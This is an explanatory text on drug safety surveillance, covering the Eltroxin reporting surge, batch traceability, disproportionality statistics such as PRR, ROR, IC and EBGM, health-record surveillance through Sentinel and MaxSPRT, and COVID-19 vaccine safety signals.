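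In New Zealand, reports of side effects surged soon after a known change to a medicine. Eltroxin, a brand of the thyroid hormone thyroxine, had been the only such medicine the government paid for since 1973. In 2007 its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, moved production from Canada to Germany. The hormone still came from the same place in Austria, but the tablets' inactive ingredients changed, which also changed their colour, size, markings and taste. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, and it received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months. *The Nocebo Effect* describes this as a nearly 2,000-fold increase in the rate.

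That review treats the surge as a nocebo effect, in which people feel unwell because they expect to. Tiredness and headaches are common, and a patient given an unfamiliar tablet may reasonably suspect it of causing them. Publicity can add to this. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories*, found that reports about a replacement antidepressant in New Zealand rose after television news covered it. France also had a surge in 2017, after Merck changed the inactive ingredients of its thyroid tablet Levothyrox.

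The timing shows that the switch set off the reports, but not why. Inactive ingredients can affect how a tablet dissolves, so some patients may have absorbed a different dose. Because almost everyone switched at about the same time, there was no comparable group still taking the old tablets. If old tablets were still available, a blinded trial of old and new tablets in identical capsules could have separated the effect of the formula from that of the tablets' appearance.

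Evidence from Israel makes it more plausible that expectations had a large effect. After an incident with Eltroxin there, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, the health ministry received new clusters of reports about thyroid tablets, including one in 2014 about a change to the information on the outside of a package.

Eprex and Eltroxin show how report counts can mislead. Patients could not see the change to Eprex, which led to a few hundred reports of a severe illness over several years. Eltroxin drew more than a thousand reports in a year and a half after an obvious change, even though its active ingredient stayed the same.

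### Names and numbers on reports

Regulators responded to such problems with rules about identifying the product. The strictest apply to biological medicines, which come from living cells or organisms and can be altered by small changes in production. European law requires adverse reaction reports for these medicines to give the brand name and batch (lot) number. A generic name is not enough, because several companies may sell versions of the same substance. *Biosimilars 101* points out that investigators struggled to identify the drug behind the red cell aplasia cases even when Europe had only three products of that type. There are now many more, and one copy of epoetin alfa is sold under three brand names.

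The rule does not cover synthetic copies of biological medicines, because their makers do not use living cells. *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* gives the example of teriparatide. One company's synthetic version is sold under 11 brand names in different European countries, so reports about it may be scattered across 11 names in a shared database.

The US FDA attaches a four-letter suffix to the generic names of newer biological medicines. Pfizer's copy of epoetin alfa, for example, is epoetin alfa-epbx. The suffix helps distinguish different companies' products, but it normally stays the same when a company changes its own formula, so a suffix on Eprex would have been the same before and after the 1998 formula change.

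A 2020 Dutch study by Klein and colleagues found that 76% of adverse event reports about one large group of biological medicines had a traceable brand name but only 5% had a batch number, according to *Biosimilars in Oncology*. The review suggests one reason is that some products have the batch number printed on the box but not included in the barcode, so somebody has to copy it by hand.

Suppose a faulty lot leads to 40 reports, each with an independent 5% chance of including the lot number. On average, two reports will include it, and there is a 40% chance that fewer than two will. If people report only 6% of harms, the typical figure for drugs, those 40 reports represent more than 600 injured patients. A regulator could easily see that the brand had a problem without seeing that one lot was responsible, and might have to withdraw the whole product.

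### Comparing the product before and after a change

Under a 2004 ICH guideline, companies that change how they make a biological medicine must also compare the old and new versions before selling the new one. The two versions need not be identical, but the company must show that any differences do not make the medicine less safe or effective. If laboratory tests leave doubt, it may have to study the new version in animals or patients.

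These comparisons can only find differences that somebody thinks to measure, as heparin's clotting test showed. Johnson & Johnson's investigators found no fault in Eprex's manufacturing process that could explain the illness, and they discovered the leached compounds through unexpected peaks in an experimental test. A clinical study might not have done better, because at the peak rate of 4.6 cases per 10,000 patient-years, it would have needed about 6,500 patient-years to have a 95% chance of including even one case.

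### Keeping a sample

US manufacturing rules require companies to keep a reserve sample of each lot of a finished drug, generally until a year after the lot expires. The sample must usually be at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests. If a lot later comes under suspicion, the company can test the sample for things that nobody was looking for when the lot was made.

Seidl and colleagues describe a case where tracing worked well. In a trial of Sandoz's version of epoetin alfa, two patients developed antibodies that neutralised the drug. The investigators tested stored syringes and others retrieved from clinics and the supply chain, and found unusual amounts of clumped protein in two batches. The levels varied greatly from syringe to syringe, which suggested that the problem came from the packaging rather than the drug. They traced it to tungsten, most likely from pins the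 syringe maker had used. When they added tungsten to fresh epoetin, the protein clumped. The link to the patients' antibodies is less certain. Some Eprex syringes in the same trial contained as much clumped protein or more, and nobody who received them developed antibodies, though those clumps came apart more easily.

In one of the two batches, some syringes had no detectable clumping, while in others up to 5.1% of the protein had clumped. A company that kept and tested only a few syringes could have missed it. A reserve sample also shows only the condition of the medicine as it left the factory. If a courier leaves a box of Eprex in a hot van, the syringes in the manufacturer's refrigerator won't be affected, so it was useful to retrieve syringes from the clinics as well.

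Any such test depends on knowing which lot to examine, and the best time to record the lot number is when the patient receives the medicine. Boven and colleagues looked for the cause of each case in the period from one to twelve months before the drug stopped working. A patient on weekly injections would have used nearly fifty syringes in that time, possibly from several lots. If nobody recorded the lot numbers at the time, a doctor who copies one from the latest box may send investigators to the wrong sample.

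## 1998 to 2004: statistical signal detection without usage figures

Nobody tests a stored sample until something makes them suspect the product. In the late 1990s, regulators had too many reports to find every suspicious pattern by reading. FDA's collection grew much faster after an overhaul in 1997, according to *Data Mining of the Public Version of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting* (Sakaeda, Tamon and colleagues, 2013). The number of possible patterns was also very large. By 2010, GlaxoSmithKline alone had 147,015 reports about 45 vaccines, in which *Signal detection on spontaneous reports of adverse events following immunisation* counts 28,425 different vaccine-event pairs.

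The natural way to rank such pairings is by reports per user, but regulators seldom knew how many people used a product. Sales figures show how many packs a company shipped, but not how many people took the drug, for how long, or how ill they already were. Statisticians therefore compared reports with other reports. According to *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025), the idea dates from the 1970s, and regulators began to use it for routine screening in the late 1990s. At a symposium in Southampton in June 2001, speakers described the methods of the British regulator, the FDA and the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala. *Signal Detection from Spontaneous Reports* notes that all three compared the number of reports of a drug and an event with the number expected if the two were unrelated.

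### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports. Of these, 400 are about drug X, and 12 of the 400 name harm Y.

| | Reports that name harm Y | Reports of other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 12 (a) | 388 (b) | 400 |
| All other drugs | 600 (c) | 99,000 (d) | 99,600 |
| Total | 612 | 99,388 | 100,000 |

Harm Y makes up 3% of the reports about drug X and about 0.6% of the reports about everything else. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

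PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 400) ÷ (600 / 99,600) = 4.98

This calculation doesn't require the number of patients. If twice as many people take drug X, all its reports should double, and 24 out of 800 is still 3%. The share of harms that people report also cancels out, provided it changes equally for every harm. A campaign that persuades doctors to report twice as many side effects of drug X doesn't change the ratio, but a news story about harm Y raises it.

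The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses the same four numbers. It compares the odds that a report names harm Y, rather than the share of reports that do:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (12 / 388) ÷ (600 / 99,000) = 5.10

The two ratios are close whenever the harm accounts for a small part of the reports, as it does here.

Two other measures start from an expected count. If drug X and harm Y were unrelated, harm Y would make up the same share of drug X's reports as of the whole database, which is 612 in 100,000. Drug X has 400 reports, so the expected count is 400 × 612 / 100,000, or 2.45. The 12 reports received are 4.9 times that number.

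### What shrinkage does to small counts

Ratios of this kind are unreliable when the counts are tiny. One report against an expected 0.02 gives a ratio of 50, and so do 100 reports against an expected 2, but the first could easily be a coincidence. A database with tens of thousands of pairings will contain many such coincidences, and sorting by the raw ratio would put them at the top of the list.

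The information component (IC), which the Uppsala centre uses, deals with this by adding 0.5 to both counts before taking a logarithm to base 2:

IC = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂ (12.5 / 2.95) = 2.08

An IC of 0 means that there were as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 about four times as many. The added halves pull the ratio towards 1, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. For the single report against an expected 0.02, the ratio drops from 50 to 2.9. For the 100 reports against an expected 2, it drops only to 40, because the halves are small relative to these larger counts.

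The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also shrinks the ratio of observed to expected reports, but the strength of the shrinkage depends on the database. The software first estimates how widely the ratios for all drugs and events normally vary, then combines that general pattern with the count for each pair. A pair with one report ends up close to the general pattern, while a pair with hundreds stays close to its own ratio. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* describes the algorithm behind the EBGM as FDA's main one for detecting signals.

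Each measure has a conventional test. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three conditions for the PRR: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. If the drug and the harm were unrelated, a value of at least 4 would occur about one time in twenty. The other tests below are the most common ones according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024).

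| Measure | Value for drug X | Usual test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.98 | At least 3 reports, ratio at least 2, chi-squared at least 4 | Passes, with chi-squared of 34 |
| ROR | 5.10 | At least 3 reports, lower 95% limit above 1 | Passes, with a lower limit of 2.9 |
| IC | 2.08 | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Passes, with a lower limit of about 1.15 |
| EBGM | Depends on the rest of the database | Lower limit (EB05) at least 2 | Unknown from this table alone |

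The true ratio has only about a 5% chance of being below the EB05 (*No evident association between efavirenz use and suicidality*). If the shrinkage were as mild as the IC's, drug X would have an EB05 of about 2.5 and would pass. In a database where most ratios are close to 1, the shrinkage would be stronger and the drug might fail.

A pass means that harm Y is disproportionately common in the reports about drug X. Cutroneo and colleagues call this a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and distinguish it from a safety signal, which also requires someone to read the reports and judge whether the drug is a plausible cause.

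### Twelve reports from six lots

Suppose drug X came from six lots of equal size, and an investigator wants to know whether one is faulty. Each lot has about 67 of the 400 reports. If harm Y is spread evenly, each lot has two reports of it.

The table compares a single lot with all other drugs. It includes lots with three and five reports because twelve reports would rarely divide evenly.

| | Reports of harm Y | PRR | Chi-squared | IC | Lower limit of IC |
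|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six lots | 12 of 400 | 4.98 | 34 | 2.1 | 1.15 |
| A lot with two | 2 of 67 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| A lot with three | 3 of 67 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| A lot with five | 5 of 67 | 12.4 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

With an even split, the PRR barely changes, but each lot has only two reports, which is too few for the PRR and ROR tests. Chi-squared also falls below 4, and the lower limit of the IC is well below 0. A program that screened lots separately would therefore flag none of them, even though the harm is as common as before. A lot with three reports passes the PRR test and narrowly fails the IC test.

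The minimum of three reports is a sensible convention. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS* does not treat smaller counts as signals because of "sparse-cell instability". The formula for the margin of error includes the term 1/a, where a is the number of reports of the harm, so the margin widens when there are few reports. With two reports, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 21.

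Splitting also creates false leads. If all six lots are identical and the twelve reports fall among them at random, some lot will receive five or more about one time in five. That lot would have a PRR above 12 and pass every test in the table, and the company might recall it for no reason. Comparing the lot with drug X's other lots instead of with other drugs would help, because it removes the effect of the drug. But the investigator would still be making six comparisons and noticing the most extreme.

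Splitting reports by lot is very useful when one lot is responsible for all the harm. Twelve reports out of 67 then give a PRR of about 30. But the investigator can see this only if the reports name the lot, and few did in the Dutch study of biological medicines.

Grouping lots that share a production step can recover some of the lost power. The Sentinel Initiative's *Use of TreeScan by Non-Sentinel Investigators* includes a 2019 simulation in which Mahaux, Bauchau and colleagues arranged batches in a family tree, from the original seed batch through intermediate batches to the final product. They searched each branch for an excess of a particular harm and corrected for the number of branches searched. If three final lots with two reports each came from the same intermediate batch, the investigator could examine six reports together. The Cutter investigators did something similar by hand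 when they grouped filling lots by production order. The method requires complete records of how batches descend from one another, which drug companies keep.

Splitting reports about a chatbot across six versions reduces statistical power in the same way. An analyst who wants to pool reports from related versions needs to know which components those versions share.

### Tests against known harms

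Evans and colleagues tried the PRR on the 15 new drugs with the most Yellow Card reports, and it produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patient's underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions shows that the method can find real harms, but it doesn't show how many the method missed.

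Testing a signal detection method requires a list of drug-harm pairs for which the right answer is already known. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used 165 pairs in which the drug is known to cause the harm and 234 in which it is believed not to. The harms were heart attack, gastrointestinal bleeding, and acute injury to the liver or kidneys. The study calculated the odds ratio and the IC from reports in VigiBase up to the end of 2019.

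| Analysis | True harms found (ROR) | False alarms (ROR) | True harms found (IC) | False alarms (IC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that the reporter suspected | 64% | 7% | 64% | 7% |
| Only reports from the drug's first five years | 40% | 3% | 36% | 3% |
| Suspected drugs and any others the patient took | 76% | 38% | 75% | 35% |

The two formulas performed almost identically, and the choice of reports that went into them mattered much more. Counting every drug the patient was taking found more true harms but also wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless pairs.

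These results probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. The reference set drew on harms already listed in prescribing information. Many doctors knew about these harms by 2019 and may have been more likely to report them as a result. The weaker result for the first five years better reflects the conditions in which a regulator needs a warning, although half of the pairs in that analysis had too few reports to calculate an odds ratio.

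Even a 7% rate of false alarms can also mean that most flagged pairs are false alarms, if real harms are rare. Suppose an analyst screens 10,000 pairs, and the drug causes the harm in 200 of them. At the rates in the first row, the analyst would flag about 129 of the 200 and about 715 of the 9,800 harmless pairs. Only 15% of the flagged pairs would be real. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore regard the method as a first screen, to be followed by clinical review of the individual reports.

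Other comparisons have found much larger differences between formulas. A Korean study by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020), also on the Sentinel Initiative's list, applied four measures to 101 kinds of event after pneumococcal vaccination. The IC flagged 40, the PRR and ROR flagged 19 each, and the EBGM flagged only cellulitis, a skin infection. The thresholds may explain much of this difference. The IC's lower limit only has to exceed 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, while the EBGM's lower limit (EB05) has to reach 2. A regulator that wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold on any of these measures, but it will then miss more harms.

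### Masking, publicity, duplicates and coding

The expected count depends on what people report about other drugs, which can lead to an effect called masking. If another drug in the invented database drew 2,400 new reports of harm Y, that harm would make up nearly 3% of the reports about drugs other than X, and drug X's PRR would fall from 4.98 to 1.02.

Fusaroli and colleagues found a probable case in VigiBase of reports for one class of drugs hiding a signal for another drug. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and account for 43% of rhabdomyolysis reports. The antidepressant venlafaxine has been on sale in the United States since the 1990s, but its link with rhabdomyolysis became visible only in 2010 when statin reports were included in the comparison. When they were removed, the link was visible in 2003, with 14 reports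 against an expected 6. If venlafaxine does cause the condition, the statin reports delayed the signal by seven years.

Publicity can create a signal where there is no harm. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against an expected 0.03. The raw ratio was 33, but the IC did not flag it because there was only one report. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, then claimed that the vaccine caused autism. In 1999 the database had 42 reports against an expected 0.4. Shrinkage does not prevent this kind of signal, because it guards against coincidence, and 42 reports were too many to be a coincidence. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionate.

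Lawsuits can have a similar effect. VigiBase contained 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, in people who had taken the cancer drug docetaxel, when 101 were expected. Nearly all of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain, and only six other reports in the database listed all seven. Fusaroli and colleagues think these reports probably came from one court case. When reports listing all seven complaints were excluded, 67 reports of anhedonia remained, compared with an expected 97.

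The formulas count every report as a separate event, so duplicates also inflate their results. If ten of the twelve reports about drug X described the same patient, there would be only three patients, and the PRR would fall to about 1.3. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, an analysis of FDA's data from 2009 to 2025, removed 3.4 million of 21.6 million records as duplicates by keeping only the latest version of each numbered case. If a patient and a doctor report the same injury under different case numbers, this step keeps both reports. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend looking for remaining duplicates by eye when reviewing individual cases.

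Counting reports of a harm requires deciding which descriptions to group together. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, can weaken the immune system, which can lead to infections. A search of VigiBase for the exact term "respiratory tract infection" found three reports when two were expected, which is not a signal. A wider search that included pneumonia, sinusitis and similar terms found 109 reports when 83 were expected, and a search for all infections found 659 when 304 were expected.

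A broad category of adverse events can hide an excess of one specific condition. Reports about efalizumab showed a clear excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, with three reports against an expected 0.1, but not of nerve damage as a whole, with 23 against an expected 16. An analyst who tries several groupings can find excesses that appear only in broad categories and those that appear only in narrow ones, but each extra search adds another chance of a false alarm.

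Reports can also code a patient's existing illness as a side effect. This error produced the largest excess among Fusaroli and colleagues' examples, 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder, in people who took lanadelumab, a treatment for that disorder. The expected number was 0.6.

Even when reports are coded correctly, the illness being treated can make a drug appear to cause harm. People who take insulin have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. VigiBase had 167 reports of ischaemic stroke with insulin, compared with an expected 114. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, it had 81, compared with an expected 166. Comparing similar patients removed the apparent signal but also shrank the sample, as splitting by lot does. Fusaroli and colleagues warn that true signals can disappear in small subgroups.

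Disproportionality also doesn't measure the quality of the reports. Two patients whose reaction returns on a second exposure can be better evidence than a ratio calculated from hundreds of vague reports. The asthma drug montelukast has no excess of reports of photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light, but the Uppsala centre identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. The reaction went away in four patients when they stopped the drug, and came back in two of those four when they started again.

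### Why a ratio is not a risk

With the same twelve reports, the PRR would be 5 whether ten thousand or ten million patients had taken drug X, so it doesn't mean that the drug makes harm Y five times as likely.

The ratio can also change when the risk of harm Y has not. If another 1,600 patients report that drug X made them feel sick, the drug now has 2,000 reports, of which 12 name harm Y. That is 0.6%, the same as for other drugs, so the signal disappears. A drug that increased every kind of harm by the same proportion might also produce no signal, because the ratio can only detect harms that stand out from the drug's other harms.

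Researchers have compared these ratios with relative risks from clinical trials and studies of patients. Cutroneo and colleagues report that the correlations were weak to moderate and held only for some types of reaction. They advise against using the ratios to decide which of two drugs is safer, because the drugs may differ in who takes them and how readily people report their side effects.

For common conditions such as heart attacks and cancers, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend searching health records instead. They consider reports better suited to rare conditions that drugs often cause. EMA similarly notes that disproportionality has found many reactions earlier than other methods, but doesn't do so for every type of reaction.

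### Too many papers and a checklist

The calculation is easy and the data are public, so anyone with a laptop can produce a disproportionality study, and researchers have published a great many. According to the podcast Drug Safety Matters, some journals have stopped accepting papers based on drug safety databases.

Many published disproportionality analyses are poor. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier reviews in which over 75% of studies left out details needed to understand or repeat them. More than two thirds overstated or misread their results, often in the abstract. Typical errors were claiming that a drug caused a harm and recommending one drug over another.

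A less visible problem is that results can depend on the choice of method. Khouri and colleagues ran seven reasonable versions of each analysis, such as one using only American reports and another using only serious cases. For about 60% of the pairs, some versions produced a signal and others did not, so a researcher could often get either answer and publish only the preferred one. However, the number of versions that produced a signal helped distinguish real harms from false ones. Real harms typically produced a signal in five of the seven versions, while false ones typically produced none.

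In response to the poor reporting, 34 specialists from universities, companies and regulators wrote READUS-PV, a checklist of 32 recommendations under 14 headings, published in 2024. Among other things, authors should name the database and the date they extracted the data, justify any reports they excluded, state the threshold for a signal, and give all results with confidence intervals, including those of any alternative analyses. They should also state that disproportionality alone cannot prove causation or measure how often a harm occurs.

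Following the checklist makes it easier to see what a researcher did, but it doesn't make the analysis sound. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that READUS-PV gives no advice on how to conduct a study. A later commentary, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, supports the checklist's aim but calls its value in reducing false positives "speculative", because nobody had yet tested it on published studies whose signals later proved right or wrong.

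## 2004 to 2021: active surveillance of health records

Voluntary reports can easily miss a rise in a harm as common as heart attacks, as happened with Vioxx, Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib. American and European regulators approved the drug in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004.

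The decisive evidence came from a trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, recounts that the trial's safety monitors advised stopping it because patients on Vioxx had significantly more cardiovascular harm than those on a placebo. The excess was 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification* applies that rate to all 80 million users to estimate a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This estimate is probably too high, because the excess emerged after 18 months of treatment and many users must have taken the drug for less time.

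Earlier studies had linked Vioxx to heart attacks. In a trial that FDA received in June 2000, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. The initial interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart. David Graham, a scientist in FDA's drug safety office, later led a study of the records of 1.39 million Kaiser Permanente patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx. It found that high doses tripled the risk of heart attack. After Vioxx was withdrawn, Senator Grassley accused FDA officials of silencing Graham several weeks before the withdrawal (KFF Health News, *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*).

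### Vioxx in two kinds of data

In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues examined retrospectively when each kind of surveillance could have found the problem. They used the voluntary reports in VigiBase and health records covering about 30 million people in four European countries.

By the third quarter of 2000, health records showed that the rate of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx was 4.5 times the rate among people not taking it. The ratio later settled at around 2. VigiBase received its first report of a heart attack with Vioxx at the end of 2003. The lower limit of the EBGM, the shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports, passed the usual threshold of 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, when Vioxx was already off the market. The lower limit then rose above 48. VigiBase eventually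 held 2,422 reports of heart attacks with Vioxx, and 93% of them were made after the withdrawal about attacks that happened before it.

The four-year gap probably overstates the advantage of health records. Patadia and colleagues knew which drug and harm to look for, and they estimate that in practice the data could have taken six months to a year to reach analysts. Their method also did not adjust for differences between Vioxx users and other people. Users had painful joints and were probably older, so something other than the drug may have caused some of the fourfold excess in 2000. The search of VigiBase may also have been too narrow. The three terms listed for it include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", which is how many doctors would describe a heart attack.

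Still, the effect may have been large enough to see in simple counts of hospital stays. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on the market, and that they closely followed national prescription rates for Vioxx and a similar drug, Celebrex. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not. This is weaker evidence than Graham's, because hospital totals don't show whether the people who had heart attacks were taking the drugs.

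### The 2007 law and Sentinel

In 2007 Congress ordered FDA to build a system for actively searching health data. According to Wechsler in the trade magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive*, the system was meant to cover 25 million patients by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008, ran a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, and began operating the full system in 2016.

Insurers and hospital networks in Sentinel keep their own patient records instead of pooling them in a central database, and FDA sends its questions to them. The network had 18 of these data partners in 2019, according to a presentation by the Sentinel Initiative (2019).

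Each partner converts a copy of its records into the Sentinel Common Data Model, a standard set of tables for data such as prescriptions and diagnoses. The conversion keeps each entry as close as possible to the original. Because the tables are the same everywhere, a single program can run on every partner's data without changes (Sentinel Operations Center, *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*, 2023).

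FDA asked whether three drugs that prevent blood clots also cause severe uterine bleeding. To answer such questions, the operations centre, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, writes a program that defines which patients to include, what counts as taking the drug and which diagnosis codes count as the harm. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns summary figures, which the centre combines, according to *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*. A partner might report, without giving names, that 4,000 women in their forties started one of the drugs and that 12 of them later had a severe bleed.

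FDA began the bleeding study with two simple counts, then compared patients using propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated chance that a patient with a given age, medical history and set of other medicines would receive one drug rather than another. Comparing patients with similar scores makes it less likely that a difference in bleeding comes from differences between the patients who received each drug. The study contributed to a new warning on the whole class of drugs.

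The design protects privacy and makes insurers and hospitals more willing to take part. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers*, the protocol of a trial that used Sentinel data from two insurers, describes the insurers as keeping physical and operational control of the data. But analysts must adapt methods designed for individual records to work on summaries.

Most of Sentinel's data are insurance claims. Claims were the quickest way to get data on 100 million people, and insurers audit them heavily because payments depend on them. By April 2024, the database covered 1.3 billion person-years and 371 million patient identifiers, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The number of people is smaller because someone who changes insurer can have more than one identifier. About 129 million were enrolled and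 adding new data.

### Weekly checks on vaccines

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with several health plans in 1990, before Sentinel existed. *Distributed data processing for public health surveillance* mentions that by 2006 the Datalink's researchers could already run queries directly at some of those plans. The Datalink is much smaller than Sentinel but faster. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) reports that automated feeds from electronic health records arrive every week, and that analysts use them to monitor all new childhood vaccines and some adult ones.

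Each week, analysts count how many vaccinated people have developed a particular condition within a set period after their injection, such as 42 days. They compare this count with the number expected from background rates, adjusted for factors such as age and sex. They include each person only after the full period has passed, so the weekly counts lag several weeks behind the injections.

Checking every week raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the vaccine is harmless. If an analyst ran 52 such tests in a year and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The real figure is lower because each week's running total includes all the earlier cases, so the test results tend to be similar. But it is still well above 5%, and it keeps growing as the checks continue. *Adjusting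 for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) gives this as the reason for using a test designed for repeated checks.

### How MaxSPRT works

The Datalink uses the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares two explanations of the count so far. One is that the vaccine has no effect, and the other is that it multiplies the risk by whatever factor fits the data best. If *c* is the observed number of cases and μ the expected number, the best-fitting factor is c/μ. When c is greater than μ, the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is:

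log-likelihood ratio = c · ln(c/μ) + μ − c

When c is no greater than μ, the analyst sets the result to zero, because the test looks only for increases in risk.

Suppose that 4 cases were expected by a certain week and 11 have occurred. The best-fitting factor is 11/4, or 2.75:

11 × ln(2.75) + 4 − 11 = 11.13 − 7 = 4.13

The data are therefore about 62 times as likely if the vaccine multiplies the risk by 2.75 as if it has no effect.

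A result of 4.13 is a signal if it reaches a critical value that the analysts set before surveillance starts. The critical value depends on the overall chance of a false alarm they will accept, usually 5%, and the maximum length of surveillance, measured in expected cases. Longer surveillance requires a higher critical value because a high result is more likely to occur by chance at some point. Kulldorff and Silva published exact critical values for weekly or continuous monitoring.

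| Surveillance ends when expected cases reach | Critical value | Is 4.13 a signal? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.63 | Yes |
| 250 | 4.11 | Yes, narrowly |
| 300 | 4.14 | No, narrowly |

Under the shortest of these plans, ten cases would not have been enough, because they give a result of 3.16, which is below the critical value. An ordinary one-off test would have required nine cases, but this plan requires eleven because the analysts can test the data every week. If the result never reaches the critical value, they stop at the planned end and conclude that they have found no excess.

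In its basic form, the test can signal after a single case if that case occurs early enough. Under the plan that ends at 20 expected cases, one case is enough if fewer than about 0.01 were expected. Kulldorff and Silva think this is unwise for vaccines already in general use, and they show that requiring a minimum number of cases has little downside. If a vaccine doubles the risk, requiring at least three cases raises the chance of detecting the increase from 92.1% to 93.6%. Signals also come slightly earlier on average, because analysts can use a lower critical value while keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

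MaxSPRT limits false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a wrong background rate. If the true rate of a condition is 20% higher than analysts assumed, they will see 264 cases on average after a harmless vaccine when they expect 220. That gives a result of 4.13, which is a signal under the plan that ends at 250. Collecting more data will tend to strengthen the false signal.

### COVID-19 vaccines: the clotting syndrome

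The COVID-19 vaccination campaigns tested both kinds of surveillance at once. Voluntary reporting revealed the most unusual harm, a syndrome of blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low number of platelets. Platelets are cell fragments that help blood to clot, so a shortage normally leads to bleeding rather than clots, and doctors had good reason to report the combination.

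In early 2021, European doctors reported cases of clots in the brain's veins after the AstraZeneca vaccine. The European Medicines Agency said on 18 March that, based on background rates, it would have expected 1.35 cases among people under 50 within 14 days of vaccination, but 12 had been reported. MaxSPRT's formula gives 15.6 for those numbers, far above any of the critical values in the table. The test assumes a complete count of cases, which voluntary reports do not provide, but missing reports would mean that the true excess was larger.

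In the United States, CDC and FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April 2021. They had received six reports of the syndrome, all in women aged 18 to 48, after more than 6.8 million doses. The pause also gave them time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

The Datalink was too small to find this quickly. Miller and colleagues' study of vaccine reports used its records on about nine million people, less than 3% of Americans. If those people had received their share of the 6.8 million doses, the rate in the voluntary reports would imply only about 0.2 cases among them. A national reporting scheme can find a very rare and striking harm even when many doctors don't report it.

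### COVID-19 vaccines: myocarditis

Voluntary reports raised the suspicion that some vaccines caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and researchers then used health records to measure how often they did. By July 2021, VAERS held 1,165 reports of myocarditis after the mRNA vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna, mostly in young men and often after the second dose, according to *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*. That was 64% of the myocarditis reports it had received for all vaccines since 1990, but the share is hard to interpret because hundreds of millions of doses had been given and publicity was intense.

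*Risks of myocarditis, pericarditis, and cardiac arrhythmias associated with COVID-19 vaccination* used records of hospital admissions and deaths in England from December 2020 to August 2021. It compared each patient's risk in the 28 days after vaccination with their risk at other times. Characteristics that stay the same, such as sex or a long-standing illness, therefore cannot explain a difference in risk between the two periods.

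| In the 28 days after | Extra myocarditis cases per million people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First dose of AstraZeneca | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| First dose of Pfizer | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| First dose of Moderna | 6 | 2 to 8 |
| Second dose of Moderna | 10 | 7 to 11 |
| Positive test for the virus | 40 | 38 to 41 |

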